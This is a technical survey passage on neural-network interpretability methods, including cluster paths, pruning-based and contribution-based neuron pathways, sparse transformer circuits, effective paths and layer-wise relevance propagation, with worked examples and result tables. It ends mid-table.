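Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, and it classified 99.25% of the test images correctly. They left out the first layer, where they expected only basic image filters, and used 30 clusters for the second and 15 for the third. With the ten classes as a last column, there are 30 × 15 × 10 = 4,500 possible paths, but most classes followed only two or three main paths. Zeros followed four, which started in clusters 17, 15, 23 and 8 and all led to cluster 7 in the next layer. Each starting cluster held between 22% and 27% of the zeros, and together the four paths covered 97.3% of them. The average images of the four starting clusters look like four ways of writing the digit.

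The thin bands contained unusual images. Cluster 3 in the third layer consists almost entirely of sixes, but a few of its images, with a coverage of 0.14%, went on to class 0. Another thin band ran from a cluster of sevens to class 1. An image on such a band is worth inspecting, but its classification may still be correct. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also use rare paths to detect unfamiliar inputs.

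For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels, İrsoy and Alpaydın used 100 and 20 clusters because faces vary more than digits. Most faces that the network labeled as wearing a hat passed through one cluster in the later layer. The earlier clusters that fed it were more mixed, and one seemed to contain faces looking slightly to the right, with and without hats. The label "rosy cheeks" had two main clusters, which differed in hair colour.

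The method also works on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates the same list of activations at each step. İrsoy and Alpaydın trained one with 50 units to recognise digits from the movements of a pen, and clustered its activations from all time steps together, so the path runs through time instead of through layers. Twos, threes and sevens began in a shared cluster of drawings with a rounded stroke at the top right. As the pen moved down, the sevens went to one cluster and the twos and threes to another, and the threes later separated from the twos. These splits support the clusters better than similar-looking images would, because they came when the pen had drawn the part that distinguishes the digits.

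Each band in a Sankey diagram connects only two neighbouring columns, so the diagram doesn't determine complete paths. Suppose clusters P and Q each send 100 inputs to cluster M, which sends 100 inputs to R and 100 to S. The bands have the same widths whether all of P's inputs go on to R or only half do. Colouring the bands by class, as İrsoy and Alpaydın do, removes some of this ambiguity. To find the complete paths, one has to count the inputs that follow each whole sequence of clusters.

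Researchers have since drawn cluster flows along other dimensions. *HOLE* (2025) uses a Sankey diagram to show how clusters within a single layer merge as the clustering threshold changes. *LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict molecular properties. It modifies the Sankey diagram to follow molecules across both layers and training stages, since an ordinary one shows change along only one dimension.

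### Four measures

Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a set of measures, so that users can judge a collection of paths by more than its appearance. Path complexity is the number of possible paths, which is the product of the numbers of clusters K_l in the L chosen layers:

Ω = K_1 × K_2 × … × K_L

Weighted purity measures how far each path keeps to one class. If n inputs follow the paths γ, and n_{γ,j} of those on path γ belong to class j, then

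purity = (1/n) × Σ_γ max_j n_{γ,j}

In the six-input example, three paths have one input each and the fourth has two inputs of one class and one of the other, so purity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 6, or 83%. Purity is always 100% when every input has its own path, so a high value is informative only when there are few paths.

Path agreement measures stability. It compares the path P of an input with the path P′ of an altered version, such as a rotated image:

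agreement(P, P′) = 1 − (number of layers in which P and P′ differ) / L

The paths 0 → 2 → 1 and 0 → 2 → 2 have an agreement of 2/3. The score for a dataset is the average over all its inputs.

The last measure, decision-alignment faithfulness, tests how well the path alone predicts the network's output. It first needs the path in a form that treats cluster numbers as names, because cluster 2 is not twice cluster 1. A one-hot code gives each layer one position per cluster and puts a 1 in the position of the cluster that the input belongs to. With three clusters per layer, the path 0 → 2 → 1 becomes

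[1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0]

The first three positions stand for cluster 0 in the first layer, the next three for cluster 2 in the second, and the last three for cluster 1 in the third. Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output from these codes. Faithfulness is the share of inputs for which the forest g and the network f give the same class:

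faithfulness = (1/n) × Σ_i [g(path of x_i) = f(x_i)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The forest's target is the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The baseline for the score is the share of inputs for which the network gives its most common answer, since a forest that always gave this answer would score that much.

### A planted shortcut

To test whether cluster paths can reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to rely on one. They added a small coloured square to each cat and dog image from CIFAR-10. In 90% of cases the square was red for a cat and blue for a dog. The network classified 96.5% of similar test images correctly. When they randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, which is close to guessing.

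They then clustered four layers, using two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. This allows 24 paths, but three of them held 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Cluster path | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 416 | 431 | a mixture of other colours |

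The paths follow the colours closely. Weighted purity fell from 0.96 on the normal test images to 0.54 on those with random colours, and accuracy fell too. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors supported the same conclusion, since even with random colours, more than 90% of the neighbours of images with a red square also had one in every layer.

The fall in accuracy is still the strongest evidence that the network relied on colour, because only the colours had changed. The paths also show that colour already separated the images in the earliest recorded layer. They are less reliable on finer details. Images with green or cyan squares shared their first three clusters with the red ones, but this is weak evidence that the network treated these colours as red until the last layer. The first three recorded layers had only two clusters each, so the other colours had to join either the red or the blue group.

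The researchers also knew what to look for. Someone auditing an ordinary network would have to look at the images on each path and notice what they have in common.

### Hair colour and the choice of K

A second experiment used a network that classifies CelebA faces as bald or as having black, blond, brown or gray hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the output of its last convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and the five output scores, with five clusters in each. Of the 625 possible paths, 131 occurred among 10,000 images, and 93% of the images followed one of the 40 most common paths.

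| Clusters given to the random forest | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Output layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| The three earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 output clusters | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 output clusters | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 output clusters | about 90% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the rise from 71% to 81% as evidence that the earlier layers provide context about the decision. A simpler reading is that the earlier layers help the forest recover some of the information lost when the output scores are clustered. The network's answer is the class with the highest of the five output scores, so the full list of scores predicts it perfectly. Grouping those scores into five clusters lowers the accuracy to 71%, but the network itself doesn't lose this information because it uses the full scores.

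More clusters raise faithfulness because each one covers a smaller range of activations and is less likely to contain inputs with different outputs. They also multiply the number of possible paths. Increasing the output clusters from 5 to 15 raised Ω from 625 to 1,875, and tripling the number in all four layers would have raised it to 50,625. With a fixed number of images, each path then has fewer examples that a person could use to interpret it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler try increasing values of K and choose the smallest at which faithfulness levels off. İrsoy and Alpaydın prefer to start with too many clusters, because splitting a natural group makes a diagram harder to read, whereas merging different groups hides a distinction.

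The choice of layers involves the same trade-off. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, 20 clusters in each of 13 layers would allow about 8 × 10^16 paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore clustered only four layers of a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 20 clusters in three of the layers and 100 in the last. This allowed 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred.

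The images followed 28,712 different paths, or 3.6% of the possible total. This percentage overstates how concentrated the paths are, because the researchers ran only 150,000 images, so at most 150,000 paths could have occurred. If the images had been spread over the paths at random, they would have followed about 137,000 of them. The actual number is about a fifth of that, which is still a clear sign of structure. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. The other 27,712 averaged fewer than three images each, too few to show what the images on a path have in common.

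Some common paths in the hair network seem informative. Two paths to "blond" differed only in the first of the four layers. One contained mostly women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond. The other contained platinum hair against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown. This suggests that background colour contributed to the errors. Confirming it would require changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

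The paths were also sensitive to small changes in the image. Kroeger and Bindschaedler added random noise and measured path agreement and accuracy. Accuracy appears to mean agreement with the network's own answer on the original image, since it is 100% for unaltered images even though the network gets only about 86% of the validation labels right. At a noise level of 0.1, path agreement was at least 97% and accuracy at least 99%. At 0.25, they were 90% and 93%. Beyond 0.5, path agreement dropped below 40% and accuracy to 73%.

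| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Both, with up to 10% rescaling | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose path agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unstable. Path agreement did fall before accuracy, though at moderate noise the difference was only three points. Shifting the image did much more damage than rotating it. The encoding may be part of the reason, because one of the four layers was convolutional and its list of activations depends on position.

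### Does the network treat inputs on the same path alike?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler hypothesize that if two inputs have the same cluster path, they go through the same intermediate concepts and the network treats them similarly. This is partly true. If two inputs have exactly the same activations in a layer that all information must pass through, everything after that layer is also the same. If their activations are very close, the outputs will usually be close too. But inputs in the same cluster can be far apart, and how much their outputs then differ depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the differences between them.

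The boundaries between clusters make the problem worse. In a layer with one unit and cluster centres at 0 and 10, for example, activations of 4.9 and 5.1 belong to different clusters, while 5.1 and 14 belong to the same one. The boundary is halfway between the centres whether or not the network's behaviour changes there. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that inputs near a boundary can share a path despite subtle differences, and they describe their paths as statistical correlations, not causal guarantees.

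This limitation remains even when faithfulness is high. The random forest shows that the clusters contain information about the output, but the network never computes a cluster number, and it may base its answer on differences within clusters. A forest could predict the output equally well from a property that correlates with the real cause, such as formal clothing in photographs of gray-haired men.

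A stricter test is to replace values inside the network with their cluster centres and see whether it still works. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small transformers that had learned to match nested brackets. They clustered the keys and queries, the lists of numbers that an attention head compares to decide where to attend, and replaced each one with its nearest centre as the model ran. The altered model mostly gave the same answers as the original on familiar bracket structures, but it differed more often on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly, and on deeper nesting. Their analysis suggests that simplified keys and queries preserve coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer ones that the model needs in new cases. The experiment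 covered one attention layer, not a whole cluster path, but it suggests that a faithfulness score measured on familiar data may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly by swapping activations between inputs. He trained two-layer transformers on symbols from an artificial process with four hidden states, then sorted the activations into four clusters. As in the pen-movement experiment, the sequence of clusters ran through time. He replaced an activation with one from another input and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, a swap within a cluster changed the predictions by 0.009 and a swap between clusters by 0.236, so inputs in the same cluster were nearly interchangeable. When the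 symbols gave little evidence, the changes were 0.001 and 0.003, so cluster membership made almost no difference.

X also repeated the clustering on an untrained transformer with the same design. In the clear setting, its clusters recovered the transitions between hidden states with an error of 0.120, compared with 0.114 for the trained model and 0.379 for shuffled cluster labels. The order was therefore already present in the input and the architecture. Training made a clear difference only in an intermediate setting, where it reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. These models were very small, and X gave k-means the correct number of states, but the same comparison would be easy to make for an image classifier. If an untrained copy of the network produces a similar Sankey diagram, the wide bands are not evidence of anything the network has learned.

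## Choosing neurons by pruning or by contribution

The clusters in the previous section describe a layer as a whole, so they don't tell us which of its neurons an answer depends on. One way to find those neurons is pruning, which means switching neurons off and checking whether the output survives. Let m be a mask, a list with a 1 for every neuron to keep and a 0 for every neuron to remove. For an input x, the pruning objective is

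minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most κ ones in m

Here Φ(x) is the output of the intact network, a is the list of its activations, and m ⊙ a multiplies each activation by its mask value. The loss L measures how much the intact and masked networks' outputs differ. Lowering κ as far as possible while the outputs still match gives the fewest neurons that leave the output unchanged.

Nobody can try every mask. The image classifier VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels, which gives 2^4,000, or roughly 10^1,204, possible masks. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut, and the shortcut affects which neurons the method finds.

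### Gates learned on a single image

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the zeros and ones with adjustable gates. They gave each channel of a trained classifier a gate λ, a number that multiplies all the channel's activations. A gate can't be negative, because that would reverse the sign of the activations and disturb the later layers. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing (DGR), learns a separate set of gates for every image by minimising

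loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i + γ × Σ_k |λ_k|

where p_i is the probability that the intact network gives to class i, and q_i is the probability with the gates in place. The first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes gates towards zero, with γ set to 0.05. The correct label doesn't appear in the loss, so the gates preserve the network's answer even when it is wrong.

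All gates start at 1. DGR then takes 30 steps of gradient descent on the one image, holding every gate between 0 and 10. It chooses the gates from the step with the lowest loss among those where the network's top answer is still the original one. If no step qualifies, it resets all gates to 1. The penalty pushes large and small gates down equally hard. With the learning rate and momentum that Wang and colleagues used, a gate with no effect on the prediction takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0.

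The channels whose gates stay above zero are the critical nodes, and linking them layer by layer gives the critical data routing path. Concatenating the gate values of all layers also gives an encoding of the image. DGR chooses only channels, so the path includes every connection between the chosen channels.

Wang and colleagues compared DGR with a simpler method that repeatedly removes the channels with the weakest activations until the top answer changes. The VGG-16 figures are in the paper, and the others are in its *Supplementary Material*.

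| Network | Channels kept by DGR | Channels kept by the simpler method | Top-5 accuracy, intact | Top-5 accuracy, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 88.1% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 72.3% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The accuracy of the single best guess can't change, because DGR only accepts gates that preserve it. DGR also has an advantage over the simpler method because it can raise some gates above 1 to make up for the channels it removes.

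Switching off the top 1% of critical nodes in the intact VGG-16, only five or six channels per image, lowered top-1 accuracy by 34%. Switching off all the critical nodes lowered it almost to zero.

When Wang and colleagues clustered 50,000 images by their gates in one layer at a time, the clusters matched the true classes more closely in deeper layers. By the tenth of the thirteen convolutional layers, the gates distinguished many classes. The complete encodings also divided images within a class. For the tench, a kind of fish, one cluster contained side views, another anglers holding their catch, and a third difficult images, including a rotated one. Human raters judged such clusters more consistent than clusters of ordinary activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%. Wang and colleagues also used the encodings to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to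 fool the network.

### How pruning can wake dead neurons

Khakzar and colleagues object that pruning can activate dead neurons, as switching off A activated E in the 18-path network. The pruned network may then reach the right output through a path that the intact network didn't use.

To demonstrate this, they wrote a deliberately bad greedy algorithm. It gives each neuron the score

s = |a × ∂Φ/∂a|

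which is its activation times the gradient of the output, and estimates how much the output would change without the neuron. The algorithm removes the neuron with the lowest score above zero, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it reaches the target size. Ordinary pruning would discard dead neurons immediately because their scores are zero. This algorithm skips them, so they remain available to wake up later.

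For example, in a variant of the 18-path network, D has a weight of 1 on both A and B, and the output is D + 1.5 × E. A, B and E are unchanged. C and F stay shut throughout, so we can ignore them. The input is again (2, 1), and the scores are in brackets.

| Neurons removed | A | B | D | E | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 0 (0) | 3 |
| A | – | 2 (5) | 2 (2) | 2 (3) | 5 |
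| A and D | – | 2 (3) | – | 2 (3) | 3 |

At the start, E is dead because its total is −3 × 1 + 2 = −1. A has the lowest score above zero, so the algorithm removes it, and E becomes active. D then has the lowest score, so the algorithm removes it too. The remaining pathway, B → E, gives exactly the original output with only two neurons.

However, this pathway responds mainly to x₂, which has no effect on the intact network's output near (2, 1). There, the intact network computes A + B, which equals 1.5 × x₁ because the effects of x₂ on A and B cancel. The pruned network computes 1.5 × B, or 0.75 × x₁ + 1.5 × x₂, so it responds twice as strongly to x₂ as to x₁. Removing B and E from the intact network would not reveal this mistake. B does matter, so the output would fall from 3 to 1, and the whole pathway would look important. The damage that Wang and colleagues caused by removing critical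 nodes therefore doesn't answer the objection.

Khakzar and colleagues then ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons that the greedy algorithm selected were dead in the intact network. The figure was about 8% for DGR when its gates started at 1, as Wang and colleagues had set them. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways overlapped less with the originally active neurons.

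Khakzar and colleagues designed the algorithm to fail, so the 69% shows what the pruning objective allows rather than what ordinary pruning does. The 8% is a fairer measure of DGR. The objective is the same whether the gates start at 1 or at random, so it can't be the reason DGR stays close to the original pathway. The main reason is probably that DGR starts from the intact network.

They also generated images that produced the strongest response when only a given pathway was available. With 98% of neurons removed, the pathways chosen by contribution for a photograph of figs produced images of figs. Most pathways chosen by pruning produced images closer to noise, though DGR started at 1 again did better.

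### Ranking neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead propose scoring every neuron once, in the intact network, and keeping those with the highest scores. Their simpler score, NeuronMCT, is activation × gradient, which the greedy algorithm also uses but recalculates as it removes neurons. A dead neuron has an activation of 0, so its score is 0 and the method can't select it.

The gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so this score can be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and a is 2. Then the output is 1, and small changes to a don't affect it, so the gradient and the score are both 0. But setting a to 0 would lower the output to 0.

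Their other score, NeuronIntGrad, uses integrated gradients to deal with this. It raises all the activations in a layer together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

c_j = a_j × ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂a_j dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as a goes from 1 to 2. Its average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. In each layer, the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer set to zero, so neurons from all layers can be ranked together.

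Neither score reliably predicts the effect of removing a neuron. In the variant network, both give A a contribution of 1, but removing A raises the output from 3 to 5 because E becomes active. Leaving out dead neurons is also a choice about what needs explaining. An explanation of why the output was 3 and not higher would have to mention that A kept E inactive.

Contribution scores can also select a pathway for a whole class. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) scored each filter in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 by multiplying its mean activation on a class by the size of its gradient. They kept the top 10% of filters in the last six convolutional layers. They left the lower layers whole because those filters detect colours and edges that all classes share. Without retraining, the reduced networks recognised 98.6% of images of their own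 class but also accepted 11% of images of other classes. With ten equally common classes, about half of the images that such a network accepts would belong to another class.

### The pathway gradient

A pathway can also show which pixels influenced the output. Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside the pathway at its activation on the image, then calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. A frozen neuron still passes on its value but no longer responds to the pixels, so the resulting map, the pathway gradient, shows only influence that runs through the pathway. Freezing doesn't change any activation, so unlike pruning, it can't activate a dead neuron.

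They prove that if all the neurons on the pathway are active, the partly frozen network is locally linear. There is a ball around the input within which no gate changes, so the gradient is the same throughout. Its radius is the smallest value of

|z| / ‖∇_x z‖

among the pathway's neurons, where z is a neuron's total before the ReLU. In the variant network, the two neurons with the highest contributions are D and B. With A and E frozen, the radius is about 1.8. In the intact network it is only about 0.2, because a small change to the input can open E's gate.

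Local linearity makes the gradient stable but not necessarily accurate. With D and B as the pathway, the gradient is 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while the intact network's gradient is 1.5 and 0. Freezing A removed the influence that cancelled the effect of x₂. Adding A to the pathway corrects the error, so the map depends on how many neurons one keeps. The local linearity in the theorem is also not unique to pathways, since an intact ReLU network is locally linear too unless some total is exactly zero, though its linear region may be very small.

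To test the maps, Khakzar and colleagues first replaced the weights of a ResNet-50 with random values, one layer at a time. The pathway gradient changed, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. Maps from some other methods barely change under this test. They then removed the least important pixels from images and measured the change in the output. In a stricter test, they removed the most important pixels, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower scores are better in both:

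| Test | Dataset | Integrated gradients on pixels | Grad-CAM | Pathway gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove least important pixels | ImageNet | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Remove least important pixels | Birdsnap | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Remove most important, retrain | CIFAR-10 | 0.741 | 0.584 | 0.574 |
| Remove most important, retrain | Birdsnap | 0.242 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The last column uses NeuronIntGrad to choose the pathway. Integrated gradients worked much better on neurons than on pixels, perhaps because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels, while a single pixel means little on its own. The scores are weak evidence that the pathways are the right ones, because Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, scores about as well without selecting any pathway. Khakzar and colleagues, however, take the scores as confirmation of the pathways.

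### Learned masks in language models

Researchers have since returned to the pruning objective for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

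Their masks cover individual neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each of these nodes has a parameter τ, and the node stays if τ is positive. Training minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. The switch from off to on has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. A removed node takes its mean activation over the training data instead of zero.

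These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for closing strings needs 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

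Pruning with learned masks also found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient-based attribution did. This does not answer the 2021 objection that a pathway can be small and match the output but still be the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues partly answer the objection. One mask has to work for every prompt in a task, which rules out coincidences that hold for a single input. They also checked that removing the circuit from the intact model ruins its performance, although the variant network shows that a false pathway can pass this check. Better evidence comes from a circuit that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. If the whole model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes, as did similarly capable ordinary models.

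Pruning could still activate nodes that were inactive in the full model. These models set all but the largest quarter of activations at each location to zero, so removing some nodes could let others into the top quarter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass stricter tests that replace activations with values from other inputs.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives the closest parallel to the 2021 result. It repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories and compared the nodes' activations before and after pruning. One node responded positively to male names in the intact model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning. Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit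 needed about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar result on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

Drori also tested circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. Each pruning prompt mentions two people of opposite genders, and the model has to choose the pronoun for the first. The shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works equally well on these prompts but fails when both people have the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender prompts, so it wasn't using this shortcut. Yet of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that scored close to zero on those prompts.

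Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used the mean, so his results don't apply directly to their circuits. He suspects that using the mean would have given more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. Normalisation layers also make the circuits less faithful by amplifying the few activations that remain. Preventing this amplification gave much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another. A commenter on his post suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

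Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used similar masks on vision transformers and limited this amplification. As in DGR, the masks had to reproduce the model's decisions, including the wrong ones. Zhang then deleted 70% of the model's weights and, for each of 100 classes, restored only the deleted weights inside that class's circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. The circuits as a whole therefore contain much of what their classes depend on. The test doesn't show that each node keeps its original role, and an average circuit has about 11,000 nodes, too many to check by hand.

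A small circuit may also be only one of several routes to the same answer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly for 14 of 16 prompts. Removing the circuit usually cut the probability of the predicted word to about an eighth, but for some prompts much of the probability remained because other neurons supported the same word.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid most of these problems by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. A language model writes a rule for when the weight matters, which they then test on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training seems to make individual parts easier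 to understand, even if pruning sometimes connects them wrongly.

### Neurons as sufficient conditions

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, ask which neurons are enough to keep a language model's next token the same when the prompt changes. They used Gemma-2-2B and took their candidates from Circuit Tracer, a tool that draws attribution graphs. The "neurons" therefore belong to a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original. Their method has four steps:

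1. Make altered versions of the prompt and record each neuron's activation and contribution to the output.
2. Rank the neurons by average contribution, and give each a target value of 6.5 times its highest recorded activation.
3. Go down the list, fixing neurons at their target values. Keep a neuron only if it makes the original output more common across the altered prompts, and stop when that output appears at least 90% of the time.
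4. Try dropping each chosen neuron, and leave it out if the 90% still holds.

Fixing an average of 1.5 neurons preserved the output for 92% of altered prompts on a sentiment dataset, and fixing an average of 2.8 preserved it for 93% on a set of factual statements. Fixing Circuit Tracer's top three, five or ten neurons preserved it for only 31% to 50%, even though Yu, Liu and colleagues also tuned those neurons' target values. The search is greedy, so it may miss a smaller set of neurons.

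WASD avoids the original form of the 2021 objection because it ranks neurons by their contributions in the running model and doesn't remove the rest of the network. But forcing a neuron far above its normal range can also activate dead neurons. In the variant network, B's activation is normally 2. Fixing it at 6.5 × 2 = 13 raises E's total from −1 to 10, so E switches on and the output rises from 3 to 29.

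The results are therefore better evidence that the neurons can control the model's output than that they explain its normal behavior. Yu, Liu and colleagues used a few Chinese prompts to find neurons that kept the output in Chinese, then fixed those neurons' activations while the model completed English prompts. The model continued in Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 60% with prompting alone. This shows that fixing the neurons can change the output language, but the model may normally choose its language by other means, with activations far from the forced values.

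## Working backward from the prediction

Pruning and contribution scores select neurons but don't determine which connections between them matter. Other methods select connections, starting at the output. The output is a sum of products, one for each unit that feeds it, so these methods can keep only the few connections whose products make up most of the sum. Each remaining connection leads back to a unit whose value is also a sum of products, so the methods repeat the selection layer by layer until they reach the input.

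The tracer takes all its values from the intact network and removes nothing during tracing, so it can't activate dead neurons as pruning can.

### Effective paths

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, developed this procedure for image classifiers. They took the idea from path profiling, which compilers use to find the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often. Their algorithm starts with the output neuron of the predicted class. For a neuron p whose value before the nonlinear function is n_p, it finds the smallest set K of incoming connections for which

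Σ_{k ∈ K} n_k × w_kp ≥ θ × n_p

Here n_k is the activation of a neuron in the layer below, w_kp is the weight of its connection to p, and θ is the share of n_p that the kept connections must supply. The algorithm ranks the products n_k × w_kp from largest to smallest and takes them in order until their sum reaches θ × n_p. It then does the same for every neuron it has reached. The neurons and connections it keeps make up the effective path.

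Suppose a neuron's value of 10 is the sum of four products: 6, 3, 2 and −1. With θ = 0.5, the kept connections must supply at least 5, so the algorithm keeps only the first. With θ = 0.8, they must supply at least 8, so it keeps the first two, which supply 9. Even with θ = 1, it keeps only the first three, which supply 11, so the negative product never enters the path. A large positive bias complicates the rule because it raises the neuron's value without belonging to any connection, so the products may not add up to the required share.

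In a convolutional layer, the algorithm treats each position in a feature map as a separate neuron. It ranks only the products from that neuron's receptive field, here meaning the patch of the layer below that the filter covers at that position. Several connections on the path can share one of the filter's weights, so Qiu and colleagues count connections and weights separately. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several activations, so the algorithm keeps only the connection from that one. Where a skip connection carries activations past some layers, the algorithm collects neurons from both routes.

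A higher θ gives a larger path. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect while using paths to detect adversarial images. They compared each image's path with the merged paths of its predicted class. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.3 made the paths about ten times smaller and detection slightly worse. Detection hardly changed between 0.5 and 1, so they chose 0.5. They could also stop tracing early, because in AlexNet the last three layers were enough to detect nearly every type of attack as well as the whole path did. However, a path that distinguishes adversarial images from normal ones may not explain the network's answer well.

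With θ = 0.5, the path can supply much less than half of the output, because the algorithm drops up to half of the value at every step and these losses compound. If all the products are positive, a path through L layers of connections supplies at least θ^L of the output, and may supply only that much. For five layers and θ = 0.5, this is about 3%.

### Relevance and critical decision paths

Once two neurons are on the effective path, the algorithm treats them alike, even if one supplies 90% of the output and the other 5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps track of the difference. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels of an image. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its score, f(x), and each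 neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer l:

Σ_i R_i^(l) = f(x)

The basic way to satisfy it is to divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to the products it receives. Neuron k passes down to neuron i the amount

R_{i←k} = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a is an activation and w a weight. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. If the neuron with products of 6, 3, 2 and −1 has a relevance of 5, for example, it passes down 3, 1.5, 1 and −0.5.

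In the 18-path network with the input (2, 1), D has all of the relevance, which is 3. It receives 2 from A and −1 from B, so it passes a relevance of 6 to A and −3 to B. A then passes 12 to x₁ and −6 to x₂, while B passes −1.5 to each. These four amounts equal the contributions of the four active paths. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule sums over the paths without listing them. It gives each neuron its activation times its gradient, the quantity NeuronMCT is based on.

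Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, used LRP to extract "critical decision paths" for measuring how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. In each layer, they select neurons in descending order of relevance, excluding any with negative relevance, until the combined relevance exceeds α × f(x). Because α applies to each layer as a whole, the losses don't multiply as they do for the effective path. But the method selects neurons and not connections, so a critical neuron in one layer may have only weak connections to the critical neurons in the next.

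To test the paths, Xie and colleagues masked the critical neurons by setting them to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed. Across five image classifiers with ten classes each and values of α from 0.7 to 1, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average. The table gives the results for the α they chose for each model, and the results of masking the other neurons or only the most relevant fifth of the path.

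| Model and images | Neurons on the path | Changed by masking the path | Changed by masking all other neurons | Changed by masking the top fifth of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
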